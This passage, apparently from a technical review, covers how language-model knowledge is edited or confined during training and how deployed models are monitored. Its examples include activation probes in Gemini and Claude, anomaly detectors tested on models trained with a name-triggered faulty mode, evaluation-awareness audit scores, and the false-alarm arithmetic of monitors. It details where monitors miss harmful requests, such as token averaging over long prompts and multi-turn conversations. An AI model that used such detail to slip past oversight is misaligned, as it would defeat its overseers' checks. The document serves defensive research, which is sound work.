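AlphaEdit tries to protect existing knowledge more strictly, by allowing only changes that leave a sample of old keys unaffected. In the *LACUNA* tests, it still couldn't selectively remove some people's details. More aggressive settings erased the details it should have kept almost as fast as the ones it should have removed. Guo and colleagues had better results with repeated edits. Changing 64 facts in four batches of 16 worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions than changing them all together. However, they used fine-tuning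 with a penalty for losing other facts, and 64 edits is far fewer than 10,000.

### Would an unpredictable sublayer be harder to edit?

These researchers chose where to edit using causal tracing, gradients, probes, or trial and error, or they edited weights they had set aside in advance. None of them chose by how hard a sublayer is to predict, so their experiments don't directly test the third premise of the oversight argument, that tools can read or change the computation that no simple substitute reproduces.

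ROME edits may be less reliable in a highly nonlinear feedforward block. ROME's formula is exact only after the nonlinearity, and it relies on a subject producing roughly the same key there in every context. In a strongly nonlinear block, a small change in the input may switch several hidden units on or off, changing the key much more than it would in a nearly linear block. If "Space Needle" has the key (1, 0) in most texts but (0.2, 1) in a travel guide, then with C as the identity, only 20 percent of the edit applies in the travel guide, and the model may still answer "Seattle" there. Averaging the key over several texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

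Nonlinearity can also make edits more specific. By switching units off, it can give two similar subjects keys with little in common, so an edit to one hardly affects the other. Edits to a nonlinear block could therefore be less likely to survive rewording but more likely to leave other facts unchanged. Researchers could check this by fitting a linear map to every block of a model, editing the same facts at each block, and comparing the linear fit with how well the edits survive rewording and spare other facts. Edit success alone would be a poor measure, since it is close to perfect at most layers.

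An attention head such as an induction head is hard to predict because it copies from the current text, which also means it has no stored fact to overwrite. An editor could weaken the copying, but that would affect every text where the model uses it, and other heads might do some of the copying instead.

### Confining knowledge during training

Developers can avoid searching for the right weights by deciding before training where certain knowledge will go. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 feedforward units in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the researchers switched those weights off so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

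They then measured how much biology text each model needed in retraining to become as good at biology as a model with nothing removed.

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
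| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the reserved weights was about as hard to reverse as never training on the subject or related subjects. The method needed 6 percent more compute to reach the same performance on general text, but it handled mislabelled articles better than filtering did, because unlabelled biology text still mostly updated the reserved weights.

The same training method can be used to test why clean removal is hard in ordinary models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the share of training steps that used the method from none to all across six models, so the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. It then applied ordinary unlearning methods without removing the reserved weights. Under two of the three methods, the best-separated models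 lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least-separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the loss was smaller by a factor of only about 1.3, which was within the margin of error. These results fit the spillover formula, in which keys that overlap less disturb each other less, though the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add removable neurons to every feedforward block, with a separate set for each sensitive subject (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They trained an 800-million-parameter model with sets for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a set had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data, and the removal held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the model to bring the subject back. One model with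 four sets can run in 16 configurations, so a developer could keep virology for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. The approach worked in models of up to five billion parameters, but the larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in its production models.

An even finer version works on single documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each feedforward block had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article activated its own random set of 100. Two articles shared about one neuron from the pool on average (100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25). The shared neurons got conflicting updates from other articles, so facts that appeared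 in only one article tended to be stored in that article's own set. Switching off that set removed the facts unique to the article but kept those that other articles also contained, much like retraining the model without the article.

These methods largely bypass the question of which sublayer is harder to predict, because the developers choose where to put the knowledge. Roland and colleagues put it in feedforward neurons, as did Ghosal and colleagues, while Shilov and colleagues used both sublayers. However, developers have to decide before training what they may later want to remove, and they need at least some labelled text for it. That is feasible for virology, but much harder for a behaviour that nobody expected until it appeared in the finished model.

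## Monitoring sublayers and the residual stream

To catch problems that nobody anticipated before training, developers can monitor a trained model's activations while it runs and flag anything that looks wrong.

The monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe read vectors from whole layers, usually the residual stream, which contains the outputs of both the attention and feedforward sublayers. Experiments so far give little reason to monitor either sublayer separately, except to find out which tokens an attention head attended to. Using unpredictability itself as an alarm works on some tasks and fails on others, and it would raise far too many false alarms where real problems are rare.

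### What the residual stream leaves out

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe four places where a detector can look for signs that a model is unsure:

- the separate writes of each attention head and feedforward block, along with the attention weights behind them;
- the residual stream;
- the probabilities of the next tokens;
- the meanings of the model's possible answers.

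A program can calculate each of these from the one before it, but not from the one after it, because every step discards information. For example, adding up the writes gives their total but loses the record of which component made each one.

Suppose an attention sublayer adds (3, 0) to the stream and the feedforward block after it adds (−3, 1). The stream has changed by (0, 1), so neither a probe that reads it after the layer nor any later layer can detect the 3. But the feedforward block read the 3 before cancelling it, so the 3 may have affected what the block wrote. A probe placed between the two sublayers would have detected it.

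The stream also doesn't directly record which positions a head attended to. Suppose a user pastes in a document and asks for the capital of France. An attention head might copy "Paris" from the document, or the model might recall it from training. If both routes produce the same vector, no probe on that vector can determine whether the answer came from the document. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that if two sets of writes have the same sum but differ in some property, a detector that reads only the sum can't recover that property. In a real model, the two vectors would probably differ a little, so a probe might still detect some evidence of the source.

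Reading a feedforward block's output separately has a different limitation, which is that the block computes its output from the stream at one position, so the output can't contain information that the stream lacked. But it can make information easier to read. Suppose two coordinates of the stream are each 1 or −1, and a request is harmful only when they differ. No linear probe on those two coordinates can detect whether they differ. If the block multiplies them and writes the product to a third coordinate, a linear probe can detect it there.

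The nonlinear part of the block therefore matters a great deal to this monitor. But the block adds its result to the stream, so the monitor can read that result there without information about which sublayer was hard to approximate.

Reading every component also produces much more data than reading the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, so its components make 1,056 writes per token, compared with 32 stream vectors if a monitor reads the stream once per layer. The attention weights add to this total, and their number grows with the length of the text.

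### Detecting answers that ignore the context

Attention weights have been most useful for detecting one kind of hallucination, where a model has the right information in its prompt and writes something else. In *Lookback Lens* (2024), Chuang, Qiu and colleagues built a detector that uses only attention maps. For each head, they compared the average weight on a token of the context with the average weight on a token the model had already written:

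lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

If a head gives context tokens an average weight of 0.008 and new tokens 0.002, its ratio is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.002) = 0.8. A linear classifier on these ratios did about as well as a detector that used the model's full hidden states. The classifier also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model after training on one with 7 billion.

*ReDeEP* (2024), by Sun, Zang and colleagues, used both attention and feedforward sublayers to detect hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents. It traced the hallucinations to two causes that occur together: attention heads that should copy from the documents fail to pass the information on, and some feedforward blocks give too much weight to knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The detector therefore scores copying and feedforward activity separately. A high feedforward score is more worrying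 when the copying score is low.

Both results concern whether an answer is based on the supplied text, which is closely related to where the heads attended. They don't show that attention maps are the best place to look for other problems. A large attention weight also doesn't prove that the model used what it attended to. Barez and colleagues recount a 2019 debate over whether attention weights are enough to explain a model's behaviour, and they urge similar care with probes, since an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use.

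### What separate components add to a probe

Liang and colleagues measured how much each of the four places they took features from helps predict whether a model's answer is correct. They first gave a probe features from the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled answers, then added, in order, features from the token probabilities, the hidden state (the residual stream) and the separate component writes. The table gives the AUROC, or AUC, for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and chance is 0.5. PopQA, like TriviaQA, is a set of factual questions.

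| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Also the hidden state | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Also the component writes | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Adding the component writes to a probe that already has the hidden state barely helps. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, including MMLU, it changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and 0.009. A perfect probe could never do worse with the writes, because they contain everything in the stream and more, but real probes learn from limited data, and extra features can make them less accurate.

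The hidden state helped most with confident errors, where the token probabilities gave little sign of a mistake. An overseer would probably most want to catch these errors, because confident wrong answers are hard to tell from correct ones.

This experiment tests only what the components add to the hidden state for predicting correctness. It doesn't test how well attention or feedforward writes would predict correctness alone. It also doesn't test whether an answer came from a document, which the attention maps could still help determine.

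In the same study, Liang and colleagues tested a reduced version of an established method that reads attention, keeping one head per layer. Of the four methods they compared, it fell furthest short of what a trained probe could extract from the same kind of information. Much of that gap may come from using so few heads. They also note that most detectors of uncertainty still use token probabilities or sampled answers, so researchers have explored internal sites much less.

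### Probes in Gemini

Detecting harmful requests is a more developed use of probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes read the residual stream at a single layer in the middle of the model. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini.

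The probes differ mainly in how they combine evidence from different tokens. The table compares four of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request. The harmless short requests are ordinary coding questions. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and some have a harmful request inserted.

| Classifier | Harmless short requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed |
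|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe scored by each head's highest token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging scores over all tokens hides a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,950 score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

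Taking the highest score avoids this, but then a single stray token can trigger the alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores highly, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 percent chance of containing at least one. The rolling probe is a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens, weighted by their estimated relevance, and takes the highest average. Several neighbouring tokens usually have to score highly to trigger the alarm.

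Probes reading the same site missed anywhere from 99 percent to none of the harmful long prompts, depending on how they combined tokens. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, adding component features changed the score by less than a hundredth. The two tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but developers of this kind of monitor would probably gain more from improving how it combines tokens than from choosing a sublayer.

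The results also vary a lot with the kind of text. The rolling probe still misses a quarter of conversations that start innocently and turn harmful over several turns. It also flags 6.7 percent of short, legitimate cybersecurity questions, roughly ten times its rate for ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes in the table only on shorter text because training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The attention probe trained on long prompts performed about as well overall as their best designs trained on short text.

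Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier. A two-step system gets much of the benefit of both by using the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and running Gemini otherwise. One such system had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap.

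### A probe on every layer of Claude

For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get harmful answers, about 1.4 percent of attempts succeeded. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

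One possible reason is that a probe on every layer can recover some of what a probe on a single layer misses. If the activations come from the residual stream, the probe can subtract the stream at one layer from the stream at the next, which leaves exactly what the two sublayers in between wrote. A write that a later layer cancels is still visible in that difference. The probe still can't separate the attention write from the feedforward write within a layer. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and more layers could also help simply by averaging out noise.

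Even this probe takes very little compute. In their example, an all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe caught nearly as many attacks as a classifier that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone. The probe's and classifier's errors overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, which suggests the activations give the probe information that a model reading only the text tends to miss.

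Anthropic then tested a two-step system on live traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. Over a month that began in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent.

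### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, whereas Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. The first receives one activation from the residual stream, at a middle-to-late layer, and writes a description of it. The second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the first copy has to include useful information in its description.

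The finished pairs explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The rest is missing from the text, and as with other reconstruction errors, its size is a poor guide to its importance. The descriptions also sometimes include false details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

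The researchers tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had captured a real but incomplete plan.

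The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the method's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also use more compute than probes. If each description is 100 tokens long, describing every token of an answer means writing about 100 times as much text as the answer itself. A developer would therefore probably use them on selected tokens or on cases already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

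Linear readouts take less compute to show which concepts a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map at each layer. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than two earlier versions did, although they present this as a preliminary result.

Anthropic also scores internal readouts when it audits a model before release. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes the scale Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link an internal state, such as the belief that the situation is a test, to something the model chose to do. For that belief, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with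 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the belief changes the model's behaviour, which someone judging the audit would need to know.

### Treating the unusual as an alarm

None of these monitors uses unpredictability as its signal. Mechanistic anomaly detection comes closer. The developer records a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags new activity that differs too much, without having to specify in advance what might go wrong.

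Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on modified versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from the other. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. They were then tested on whether they could detect the faulty behavior on harder questions with names they hadn't seen.

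One standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the trusted activations average (0, 0), with a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The point (10, 0) then has a distance of 1, while (0, 5) has a distance of 5. The second point is closer to the average in ordinary (Euclidean) distance but more unusual, because trusted activations vary much less in the second coordinate.

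The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but little better than chance on some other tasks, even where the model had clearly learned both ways of behaving. No detector worked on every task and model. The population task was unusually hard because the correct answers changed from nearly all "true" on the easy questions to nearly all "false" on the hard ones. That shift may have made the detectors less accurate, but a real deployment can also differ sharply from the examples a developer trusted.

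Johnston and colleagues also compared detectors that used the residual stream with detectors that used estimates of how much each attention head affected the model's answer. With the Mahalanobis distance, the residual-stream detectors scored 0.82 on average in Mistral and the attention-head detectors scored 0.83, but in Llama the averages were 0.74 and 0.64. The attention-head detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where the residual-stream detectors failed completely. Heads may therefore contain some extra information, although a simple combination of the two did no better.

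Using readable features made little difference either. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a new prompt but had never been active on the trusted ones. Its scores across tasks and layers had a 0.99 correlation with the Mahalanobis detector's. Detection also generally worked best where the two modes were well separated linearly in the model's activations. In those cases, an ordinary linear probe would probably work too, if the developer had labelled examples of the faulty mode.

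An alarm may also respond to something harmless. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used one name and every faulty prompt used another. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection became harder on most tasks. The detectors had apparently been responding partly to an unfamiliar name, and not only to a change in how the model worked out its answer.

Training a probe on a related problem doesn't reliably solve this. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements, then used it to detect the faulty mode, where it averaged only 0.64 in Mistral. The probe's design came from earlier work at Anthropic on detecting deliberately deceptive models, where probes had done much better.

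### Ordinary learning can look suspicious

These detectors at least compare a model with trusted examples. The oversight proposal would use a cruder signal, the part of a sublayer's output that a simple substitute can't reproduce. Much of that part comes from normal use. For example, Adler and colleagues' mean-field deviation rises when a prompt contains repeated text or examples of a task.

Models rely on this kind of computation when a user pastes in three customer complaints with the right category for each and asks for a fourth to be classified, or when a programmer's file uses the same variable names throughout. An alarm on unpredictable attention would probably fire more on these prompts than on a short, plainly worded request for help with a crime, because the model needs little context to process that request.

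A developer could measure what is normal for each kind of prompt and look for departures from that. But this is anomaly detection again, and it depends on trusted examples in the same way. It would also require a way to identify each prompt's kind.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose 1 passage in 100,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 90 percent of harmful passages but also fires on 5 percent of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

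0.00001 × 0.9 / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,600. The alarm isn't a bad classifier. Harmless passages are just so common that a small fraction of them swamps everything else.

It is better than most of the anomaly detectors. If the scores of harmful and harmless passages follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90 percent of harmful passages with 5 percent false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.98. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85, roughly the best average for Mistral among the methods trained only on trusted examples, would catch only about 43 percent at the same false alarm rate.

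A second check helps a lot. The table covers 100 million passages, 1,000 of them harmful, on the assumption that each check after the first keeps 90 percent of the real alarms it receives and 1 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 900 | about 5,000,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| After a second check | 810 | about 50,000 | 1 in 63 |
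| After a third check | 729 | about 500 | 59% |

The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the second check wrongly flags the same harmless passages as the first, it will remove far fewer than 99 percent of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers make less similar errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Combining two monitors that both measure how unusual an activation is would probably help less, since most of Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

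Anthropic's two-step system similarly narrows the traffic it flags from 5.5 percent to 0.05 percent. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges were harmful, only about 1 in 50 flagged exchanges would be harmful, even if the system caught every harmful one.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. That rate would be intolerable if a human had to investigate each case, but it is easier to accept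 when the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still block some harmless uses.

The same monitor can be much more useful in an audit, where researchers choose situations that are likely to bring out a problem. If 40 percent of the transcripts contain the behaviour they are looking for, about 92 percent of the monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 5,600 on ordinary traffic.
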